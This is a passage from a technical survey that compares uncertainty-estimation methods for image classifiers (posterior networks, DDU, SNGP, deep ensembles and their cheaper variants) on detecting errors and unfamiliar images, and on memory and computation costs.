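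$\alpha_0$ should fall as corruption gets stronger, but a fall does not establish calibration. If all the evidence supports one of ten classes and $\alpha_0$ falls from 10,000 to 1,000, the top probability changes only from 0.999 to 0.991. Measured by $\alpha_0$, confidence has fallen tenfold, but a user who reads the probabilities would hardly notice. A calibration test has to compare the predicted probabilities with accuracy at each corruption strength.

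In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether uncertainty predicts mistakes on corrupted images. They trained each method five times with the same ResNet-50 architecture and pooled the clean test images with images at all five strengths of each corruption. They call their measures "calibration", but most single-pass methods in the study return a score instead of a probability, so the measures assess only how well uncertainty ranks mistakes above correct predictions.

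The first measure is the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The second, rAULC, is based on ranking the predictions from most to least certain. The accuracy of each top share of the ranking is divided by the overall accuracy, and these ratios are averaged. The average minus 1 is then divided by the value for a perfect ordering. A random ordering scores about 0. Suppose a model makes three right predictions and one wrong one. Before the final division, ranking the wrong one last, which is the perfect ordering, gives 0.25, and ranking it third gives 0.139. The rAULC for the second ranking is therefore 0.139/0.25, or 0.56.

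| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy, clean (%) | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-10-C rAULC | CIFAR-100 accuracy, clean (%) | CIFAR-100-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 91.0 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 62.8 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5 | 0.866 | 0.829 | 61.5 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| SNGP | 90.3 | 0.833 | 0.766 | 61.1 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| Softmax entropy | 88.2 | 0.782 | 0.708 | 61.0 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
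| PostNet | 88.2 | 0.784 | 0.676 | 52.0 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| DUQ | 86.0 | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 88.4 | 0.673 | 0.441 | 60.9 | 0.635 | 0.339 |

The ensemble and dropout did best on both datasets. Among the single-pass methods, only SNGP consistently beat the entropy of an ordinary softmax. PostNet roughly matched softmax entropy, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was nine points lower, which Postels and colleagues attribute to the small latent space it needs for stable training. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100 because its class centroids became too noisy.

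The scores Postels and colleagues chose put the density methods at a disadvantage. For PostNet, they used the largest concentration instead of the top mean probability, although the largest concentration misses ambiguous images. For DDU, they used density without the softmax entropy that its developers intended for ambiguous images. The results therefore show that density alone predicts mistakes poorly, but leave open how well these models would do with all their outputs.

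The encoders may also have been weak. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 88.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 95% that Carlotti and colleagues got with a WideResNet. In the study with the ResNet-50, DDU detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.663, while Carlotti's similar combination of Gaussians and spectral normalization reached 0.966.

Postels and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results of density methods. The first is that features contain much information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct, so an unusual position in feature space need not mean a mistake. The second is that a single-pass method uses only one network, while a full account of the uncertainty would average the feature distribution over all networks that fit the data. The second could explain the ensemble's lead, but it cannot explain why density did worse than softmax entropy, which also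 comes from one network. The first explanation fits that result better.

They also tested whether stronger protection against feature collapse helps, using small networks trained on MNIST and test digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They found no clear benefit from stronger constraints for DUQ, SNGP or DDU. Only a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input ranked mistakes better as the constraint grew. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and weather, where the networks classify every pixel, DDU's rAULC was −0.04, slightly worse than random ordering. The ensemble scored 0.81 and softmax entropy scored 0.82.

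### Unfamiliar images

An image of a house number has no correct label among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so neither ECE nor the ordinary Brier score applies. Carlotti and colleagues instead measure the squared distance between the prediction and equal class probabilities, here called the OOD Brier score:

$$\sum_k \left(\bar p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2.$$

With ten classes, the score is 0 when all classes are equally probable and 0.9 when one class has probability 1. If one class has probability $c$ and the others share the rest equally, the score is $\tfrac{10}{9}(c-0.1)^2$, so a confidence of 0.42 scores 0.11 and one of 0.71 scores 0.41.

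| Trained on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | OOD Brier, CIFAR-100 | OOD Brier, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.522 | 0.420 |
| DIP-EDL | 0.900 | 0.966 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| Re-EDL | 0.860 | 0.910 | 0.661 | 0.630 |
| R-EDL | 0.848 | 0.874 | 0.360 | 0.326 |
| DAEDL | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.409 | 0.384 |
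| PostNet | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| EDL | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.096 | 0.049 |

The fairest comparison is between DIP-EDL and the ensemble because they share a network design. They rank unfamiliar images about equally well, and the small difference on house numbers is within the variation between runs. DIP-EDL is much less confident on those images, so a user who sees only the final probabilities gets a better warning from it.

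PostNet does worse than the ensemble on every measure except the OOD Brier score on CIFAR-100. Carlotti and colleagues argue that it also does worse than DIP-EDL because it estimates density in a jointly learned latent space. The comparison cannot confirm this, because PostNet also had a different and less accurate encoder. In its developers' tests, PostNet had 88.0% accuracy and detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.776 here.

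Because DIP-EDL rescales its density, it can rank an image as unfamiliar and still give a confident prediction. An image five standard deviations below the average training log-density stands out clearly in the ranking but still has evidence of about 270. If the classifier is certain of one class, the final probability of that class is 0.97, so the prediction has hardly moved towards equal probabilities.

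A developer could multiply the evidence by a smaller constant to improve the Brier score on unfamiliar images, but this would worsen the score on familiar ones. When Carlotti and colleagues reduced the evidence to a tenth, the OOD Brier score on house numbers fell from 0.122 to 0.060, while the Brier score on familiar images rose from 0.100 to 0.115. When they multiplied the evidence by ten, the OOD score rose to 0.199 and the familiar score fell to 0.092. At every setting they tried, DIP-EDL was less confident than the ensemble on unfamiliar images and had a worse Brier score on familiar ones.

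On MNIST, the density estimate did much better. DIP-EDL classified 99.5% of the digits correctly and reached AUROCs above 0.999 on Japanese characters and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. PostNet's AUROCs were 0.960 and 0.994, and the ensemble's were 0.983 and 0.997. DIP-EDL's OOD Brier scores were close to zero. But its density model for MNIST, a chain of ten networks each with 20 blocks of 1,024 units, was far larger than the LeNet classifier it accompanied.

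Re-EDL ranked images perfectly but gave poor probabilities. It separated Omniglot characters from digits with an AUROC of 1.000, but its OOD Brier score was 0.543, which is the score an image gets when it is classified with 80% confidence. The ensemble's probabilities were also poor, though less so, with an OOD Brier score of 0.384.

Carlotti and colleagues also tested the methods on spectra from the LAMOST telescope, which record an object's brightness at 3,000 wavelengths. The classifiers separated galaxies from quasars, with stars as the unfamiliar class. The ensemble and DIP-EDL both reached 89.3% accuracy, but the ensemble detected stars better, with an AUROC of 0.743 compared with 0.679 for DIP-EDL, and had slightly better Brier scores on both familiar and unfamiliar objects. The density estimate therefore does not always reduce confidence on unfamiliar inputs more than an ensemble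 does.

Most other methods failed on the spectra. R-EDL, Re-EDL and DAEDL all had an accuracy of 77.1%, the share of quasars in the training data, which suggests that they classified every object as a quasar. PostNet reached 73.3% and detected stars little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.532. It had only a linear encoder in this test, so the result is weak evidence against posterior networks. The area under the precision-recall curve was above 0.98 for every method, including those near chance, because most of the test objects were stars.

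### Whether equal probabilities are the right target

EDL has the best OOD Brier scores on CIFAR-10 but the worst AUROCs. Its accuracy varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so some of its networks had probably learned little and gave every class nearly equal probability. PostNet shows the same pattern on the spectra, with the lowest OOD Brier score of all methods, 0.030. In the ablations by Carlotti and colleagues, a model that always gave every class equal probability had a perfect OOD Brier score of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 10%.

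A model can have a good AUROC and still be badly underconfident on familiar images. When Carlotti and colleagues left the number of training images out of DIP-EDL's formula, the evidence became tiny for all images. Accuracy stayed at 95.0% and the AUROC for house numbers at 0.969, and the OOD Brier score fell to zero. But the Brier score on familiar images rose to 0.765, close to the 0.9 of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. The OOD Brier score is therefore useful only alongside the Brier score on familiar images.

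The best argument for giving all ten classes equal probability is the worst-case argument behind SNGP. Equal probabilities have an ordinary Brier score of 0.9 whichever class is correct, while a certain answer scores 2 if it is wrong. This argument assumes that one of the ten classes is correct, which may be true for a badly damaged photograph but not for a picture of a house number. Every class is wrong for a house number, so a calibrated confidence would be zero, but the highest of ten probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.1. With two classes, it is at least 0.5, which some users would consider high enough to act on.

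Equal probabilities are also a questionable target for images that resemble a known class. CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, and a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels one a truck with 80% confidence gets an OOD Brier score of 0.54, although most people would accept the label.

The target matters most when a system gives the user only a list of probabilities, because that list then has to express unfamiliarity. A system that reports density or vacuity separately can withhold its prediction for any image beyond a threshold, so the probabilities for those images have no effect. This requires a good ranking and a sensible threshold. A developer can set the threshold from familiar images alone, for example by flagging the 5% with the lowest density.

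## Memory, computation and accuracy

An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times as much computation to train and run, and ten times as much memory to store, as one network, while a posterior network needs about as much as one. The value of this saving depends on which of these requirements matters and on how else the same resources could be used. Instead of training ten full networks, a developer can let the ensemble members share weights, train several thin networks in place of one wide one, or train a single network to imitate an ensemble.

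### Storage

A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 11.2 million weights. At four bytes per weight, it takes up about 45 MB, which is almost exactly the size Quint (2026) measured in *Perturb and Correct*, a paper about building an ensemble from one trained network. Ten such networks take up about 450 MB.

PostNet's flows add almost no memory. At 48 parameters per class, ten classes need 480 parameters, or about 2 kB. The 80 per class that Charpentier and colleagues report would raise the total to 800. PostNet could even be slightly smaller than an ordinary classifier, because the last layer of a ResNet-18 uses 5,130 parameters to turn 512 features into ten logits, while a layer that returns six latent features needs only 3,078.

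The flows remain small even with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hofman and colleagues used 16 latent dimensions and six layers per class, for a total of 108,000 parameters, compared with 26 million weights in a ResNet-50. Density models fitted to the full feature vector can be much larger. On CIFAR-10, DDU's ten covariance matrices add only about 12% to the size of a ResNet-18. But for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, 1,000 separate matrices contain 2.1 billion distinct numbers. At 32 bits each, they take up 8.4 GB, about eight times the storage of ten ResNet-50s.

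### Training time, working memory and delay

Hofman and colleagues report that single models took about 30 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, and ensemble-based models, which had ten members, took about 5 hours. On ImageNet, the times were about 3 and 25 hours. These are rough times for each type of model in general, so they don't show how much training time PostNet's flows add.

A developer with ten processors can train all members at once in 30 minutes, but this still uses 5 hours of processor time. At prediction time, members can also run in turn on one processor or in parallel on several. This choice affects working memory and delay but not storage or the total amount of arithmetic. The table compares ten members with one network of the same size.

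| Cost | Ten members in turn | Ten members in parallel on ten processors |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time for training | 10 times | 10 times |
| Waiting time for training | 10 times | Same |
| Storage | 10 times | 10 times |
| Working memory for weights | Same, if each member is loaded only when needed | 10 times |
| Arithmetic per image | 10 times | 10 times |
| Delay per image | 10 times, plus loading | About the same |

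Loading the weights can take longer than the prediction. If the members don't fit in memory together, a device has to read all 450 MB of weights to process a single image, which takes 0.45 seconds at 1 GB per second. A hospital that processes a night's scans together can avoid most of this loading by running one member on all the scans before it loads the next, but a camera that has to respond to every frame can't wait to collect a batch.

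PostNet's latency is slightly higher than that of a single network. In tests by NatPN's developers, PostNet's ten flows added roughly 20% to the latency of a single ensemble member, and NatPN's one flow added about 5%. The flows need little arithmetic, but each consists of several small steps that must run one after another. With a larger encoder, they would account for a smaller share of the latency.

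Tuning can cancel the saving in training time. NatPN's developers tried 60 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10. At 30 minutes each, these would take 30 hours, six times as long as training a ten-member ensemble with standard settings.

A developer may also accept longer training to reduce the number of labels needed. Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added another 1,000 in each of nine rounds, choosing the images the model was most uncertain about. They trained the model from scratch each time, so a ten-member ensemble required 100 training runs, compared with 10 for an ordinary network. The ensemble's accuracy, averaged over the rounds, was 84.3%. An ordinary network reached 81.5% when they chose the images with the smallest gap between its two highest class probabilities, and 79.4% when they chose images at random.

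An ensemble with randomly chosen images already matched the 81.5%, so most of the ensemble's advantage came from better classification. PostNet reached only 79.5%, about the same as the ordinary network with random images. Its vacuity may be a poor measure of how much data the model has seen in a region, but its lower accuracy as a classifier could also explain the result. DUQ, which also uses a single network, reached 82.4%, so single-pass methods do not always score low.

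### What the same memory buys

A ten-member ensemble has ten times as many weights as one of its members, so some of its advantage may come from size alone. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) held the total number of weights constant to remove this difference. For each budget, they trained one wide network, two narrower ones, four narrower still, and so on, and averaged the predictions within each group. They used VGG16 and a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and varied only layer width.

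The number of weights grows with the square of the width, because a layer has a weight for every pair of input and output channels. A network a quarter as wide therefore has a sixteenth of the weights, so one WideResNet-28-10 with 36.8 million weights uses the same memory as sixteen thin networks with 2.3 million each. On CIFAR-100, the single wide network reached 80.6% accuracy and the sixteen thin ones reached 82.5%.

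Good settings for a wide network may be bad for a thin one, so Chirkova and colleagues ran the comparison in two ways. In one, all networks used the same settings, without regularization. In the other, a search chose the learning rate and regularization for each network size. Splitting the memory among several networks helped in both. Tuning mainly improved the wide networks, so with tuning, the best ensembles had fewer, larger members. Because the search optimized individual networks rather than ensembles, it may have put the ensembles at a slight disadvantage.

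Splitting also improved the log-likelihood at the best temperature for the same combinations of architecture, dataset and budget. The best number of members was usually the same as for accuracy or slightly higher. These tests cover only familiar images, so they don't show whether thin ensembles detect unfamiliar ones better than a single wide network.

A weight budget can be too small to split among the members of an ensemble. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between members but not the errors they share, and very thin networks share many errors because none of them can represent the task well. Chirkova and colleagues found that a single network outperformed an ensemble only at several of the smallest budgets. The budget below which splitting stops helping depends on the architecture and is much lower for WideResNet than for VGG. In most cases, splitting still helped at budgets several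 times smaller than the standard 36.8 million weights for WideResNet and 15.3 million for VGG16.

A ResNet-18, with 11.2 million weights, is probably large enough for splitting to help, though it was not among the architectures tested. Splitting it into four networks of half its width would give each one 2.8 million weights. Splitting is much less likely to help a network the size of LeNet, which has about 60,000 weights.

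Splitting also leaves the total arithmetic about the same, because the number of multiplications in a convolution also grows with the square of the width. An ensemble of thin networks can therefore match a posterior network in both storage and arithmetic. It may still take longer to run, since graphics processors handle a few large operations more efficiently than many small ones. The standard comparison makes every ensemble member as large as the posterior network's encoder, so it overstates the memory and computation an ensemble needs.

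In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues found that one larger network can reproduce an ensemble's gains in accuracy, uncertainty estimation and robustness to shifted data. An ensemble's performance on unfamiliar data closely followed its accuracy on familiar data, and diversity among the members contributed little beyond that. These findings are compatible with the fixed-memory results, because a single network may need more weights than the ensemble to reach the same accuracy. They also mean that a fair test of a posterior network should include an ordinary softmax network of equal accuracy as well as an ensemble.

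### Ensembles that share weights

BatchEnsemble stores one full set of weights and a small adjustment for each member. If $W$ is the shared weight matrix of a layer, member $m$ uses

$$W_m = W \circ (r_m s_m^\top),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries, and $r_m$ and $s_m$ are vectors with one number per output and input channel. A convolution with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 filters has 2.36 million weights, but each member adds only 1,024 numbers to it. Ten members increase the storage of a whole ResNet-18 by about 1%.

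The amount of arithmetic per prediction does not shrink in the same way. Since $W_m x = r_m \circ \big(W(s_m \circ x)\big)$, a processor can run all members as one large batch with the same matrix $W$. This is convenient on a graphics processor, but the batch still contains ten differently scaled copies of every image.

An ensemble with a shared backbone trains one encoder and then fits ten separate linear output layers to its features. Prediction needs only one pass through the encoder, and the nine extra output layers add about 0.4% to the parameter count of a ResNet-18. Hofman and colleagues compared both methods with a full ensemble, with ten members in each ensemble. The table gives AUROCs for detecting OOD images.

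| Method | Added storage, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | – | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 900% | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.820 |
| BatchEnsemble | about 1% | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.761 |
| Shared backbone | about 0.4% | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.733 |

BatchEnsemble did no better overall than a single softmax network, despite doing ten times the arithmetic. The shared backbone with ten output layers did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. This is likely because fitting a linear softmax layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so different random starts have no separate local optima to reach. All ten output layers then move towards the same solution, and their remaining disagreement is mostly training noise. In the same benchmark, DDU matched the full ensemble on CIFAR-10 with one network, scoring 0.899 and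 0.935, while PostNet scored 0.837 and 0.887.

Packed ensembles, a design from 2022, place several thin networks side by side inside one wide network. They use grouped convolutions, which divide the channels into groups and connect each group only to itself. With $M$ groups, a layer has $1/M$ as many weights as an ordinary layer of the same width. Doubling the width multiplies the weights by four, and dividing the layer into four groups cancels that increase, so four members fit into the storage of one network. This is close to the split that Chirkova and colleagues tested, but all the members run in a single pass.

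Changing the uncertainty score can also improve an existing ensemble's OOD detection without using more memory. The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class and considers all probability distributions within those limits. Its epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in that set. Hofman and colleagues applied this score to the ten networks they had already trained, which raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918 for near-OOD images and from 0.928 to 0.952 for far-OOD images.

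### Building an ensemble from one trained network

Perturb and Correct, Quint's method, avoids training more than one network. For each new member, it randomly changes the weights of one hidden layer and then refits the next layer to undo the effect on training images. If $h(x)$ and $\tilde h(x)$ are the hidden layer's outputs before and after the change, and $W_0$ and $b_0$ are the next layer's original weights, the refitted weights minimize

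$$\sum_x \big\lVert W\tilde h(x)+b-(W_0h(x)+b_0)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert b-b_0\rVert^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem, so it needs neither gradient descent nor labels. The members agree on images similar to the training data but can differ on others.

Suppose a hidden layer has two features that are always equal on training images, and the next layer adds them. A familiar image with features (1, 1) gives 2. In one ensemble member, a random change adds half the second feature to the first. In another, it subtracts half the second feature from the first. With no constant term and a very small $\lambda$, the refitted weights are about (0.77, 0.85) in the first member and (1.2, 1.4) in the second. Both members still return 2 for the familiar image. For an unfamiliar image with features (2, 0), the original network returns 2, but the two members return 1.54 and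 2.4. This disagreement indicates that the image breaks the training pattern of equal features.

If the correction also works for an unfamiliar image, the members agree on that image and the method fails to detect that it is unfamiliar. Quint notes that a shift in the data therefore does not necessarily increase disagreement among the members.

On CIFAR-10, Quint built 50 members from a ResNet-18 and compared them with a deep ensemble of five. The near-OOD images came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images from MNIST, SVHN and two sets of textures and scenes. To compare memory and computation, Quint used a deep ensemble of 50 instead. The table also includes figures for an ensemble of five, scaled down proportionally from the ensemble of 50.

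| | Perturb and Correct, 50 members | Deep ensemble, 5 members | Deep ensemble, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 95.6 | 96.6 | – |
| Near-OOD AUROC | 0.916 | 0.911 | – |
| Far-OOD AUROC | 0.951 | 0.946 | – |
| Training and construction | at most 2.3 hours | 11 hours | 111 hours |
| Storage | 45 MB | 224 MB | 2.2 GB |
| Delay per image | 7.5 ms | about 0.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Training the original network takes nearly all of the 2.3 hours. Building the 50 members adds at most about 100 seconds, a limit Quint derived from a longer run. The time for the 50-member deep ensemble is also calculated, as 50 times the training time of one network.

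Compared with a five-member ensemble, Perturb and Correct takes about a fifth of the training time and detects unfamiliar images about equally well. But it takes roughly ten times as long to process each image. Its accuracy is also a percentage point lower, because its members copy the original network on familiar images. The 45 MB figure assumes that the program rebuilds the members when it starts. Storing their refitted layers instead takes about 470 MB, twice as much as five complete networks. Perturb and Correct's peak working memory was slightly higher than that of the 50-member ensemble.

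Sharing the unchanged early layers would reduce the delay. The chosen layer lies in the last of ResNet-18's four stages, which accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic. Running the first three stages once and the last one 50 times would take about as much computation as 13 full passes. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, Quint changed only the final block and ran 20 members at 98.4 images per second, compared with 100.4 for the original network.

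In the ImageNet test, the Mahalanobis distance, a simpler score, detected OOD images better than Perturb and Correct. It measures how far an image's features lie from the mean of each class, relative to the spread of the data. Its AUROCs were 0.788 for near-OOD and 0.926 for far-OOD images, compared with 0.765 and 0.879 for Perturb and Correct. On CIFAR-10, Perturb and Correct did better than the Mahalanobis distance, which reached 0.880 and 0.933. Neither feature distance nor disagreement is therefore better on every dataset, even in tests by the same researcher.

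The method also needs some tuning. On CIFAR-10, doubling the size of the random changes lowered accuracy from about 96% to 35%. Quint tried 54 combinations of settings for each trained network and chose among them using only familiar images. At 100 seconds per combination, the search takes about an hour and a half, which is less time than training one more network.

### From an ensemble to a Dirichlet distribution

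Ensemble distribution distillation, which Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales proposed in 2020, uses an ensemble only during training. Each of the $M$ members gives a list of probabilities $p^{(m)}$ for every training image. A single network then learns to output the Dirichlet distribution under which these lists are most likely, by minimizing

$$L = -\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)+\sum_k\ln\Gamma(\alpha_k)-\sum_k(\alpha_k-1)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\ln p_k^{(m)}.$$

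With a ten-member ensemble, the developer trains the ten members and then one more network that learns from their predictions. Training all eleven takes about 5.5 hours at the CIFAR-10 speed of Hofman and colleagues. After that, the developer stores and runs only the final network. Its training target includes the spread of the members' predictions, so this method avoids the theoretical problem with learning from single labels.

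The only information the loss takes from the members is their average log-probabilities, so it is sensitive to very small probabilities. If one member gives a class a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.000001, averaging the log-probabilities is equivalent to a probability of 0.0003, whereas averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.05.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the method on measurements from electric motors. The distilled network classified 93.7% of the familiar examples correctly, nearly six percentage points less than the ensemble. Its area under the precision-recall curve for detecting the two held-out classes was 31.2 out of 100, well below the scores of both the ensemble and PostNet. Charpentier and colleagues developed a competing method and used small networks on tabular data, so the results may not carry over to photographs. One likely reason for the distilled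 network's weaker results is that accurate members agree on nearly all their training data, which leaves few examples of disagreement to learn from. Shen and colleagues trained the members on random subsets of the data, which creates more disagreement for the distilled network to learn.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki run every ensemble member at prediction time and fit a Dirichlet distribution to the outputs for each image. The fit adds almost no time to running the ensemble. Their largest ensemble had 50 ResNet-18 networks, which together take up more than 2 GB. They trained each network for 20 epochs, or 1,000 in total, compared with 30 for one evidential network.

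Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also tested ensembles of 5, 10, 20 and 30 networks, and refined each fit with 20 further steps towards the most likely Dirichlet distribution. The refinement slightly improved accuracy for the smallest ensembles. For larger ones, it barely changed accuracy and often worsened the log-likelihood, so they dropped it.

Their estimate of the total concentration from a class's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\mu(1-\mu)/\sigma^2-1$, can fail when a small ensemble disagrees strongly. Suppose two members output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Each class has a mean of 0.5 and a sample variance, which divides by $M-1$, of 0.48, so the estimate is −0.48. A Dirichlet distribution can't have a negative concentration. The method discards invalid estimates and averages the rest, but here the estimates for both classes are invalid, so there is nothing to average. With 50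 members split equally between these outputs, the estimate is 0.02, which is valid and correctly indicates almost no evidence. A developer with a small ensemble would need a special rule for images that cause such strong disagreement, because a warning matters most for them.

Using several networks also makes the result depend less on chance. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 50 ordinary classifiers on a medical dataset, differing only in their random starts, and let each decline uncertain cases until its error rate was 10%. The share of cases they still classified ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%. A developer who trains only one network would have to test it on labelled data to know where in that range it falls.

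### Phones and microcontrollers

Hofman et al., Quint, and Chirkova et al. ran their experiments on graphics processors, which work most efficiently on many images at once. Phones and microcontrollers often process one image at a time, with much less memory, so the relative delays may differ on these devices and are harder to predict than the storage requirements.

A microcontroller with 1 MB for weights cannot hold a ResNet-18, which takes 11 MB even at 8 bits per weight. A LeNet with 60,000 weights takes 240 kB at 32 bits per weight, so four fit, but ten need 2.4 MB. At 8 bits, ten take 600 kB and fit. Running the ten in turn requires working memory for the intermediate results of only one network, but takes ten times as long as running a single network.

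At this size, one larger network may be the best use of the memory, because Chirkova and colleagues found that splitting memory among several networks stops helping at the smallest budgets. A posterior network suits that choice well, since its flows add only 2 kB. However, the flows are harder to compress than the encoder, because the density can vary by more than twenty orders of magnitude across the latent space and an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. A developer would have to store the logarithm of the density or keep this small part of the calculation at higher precision.
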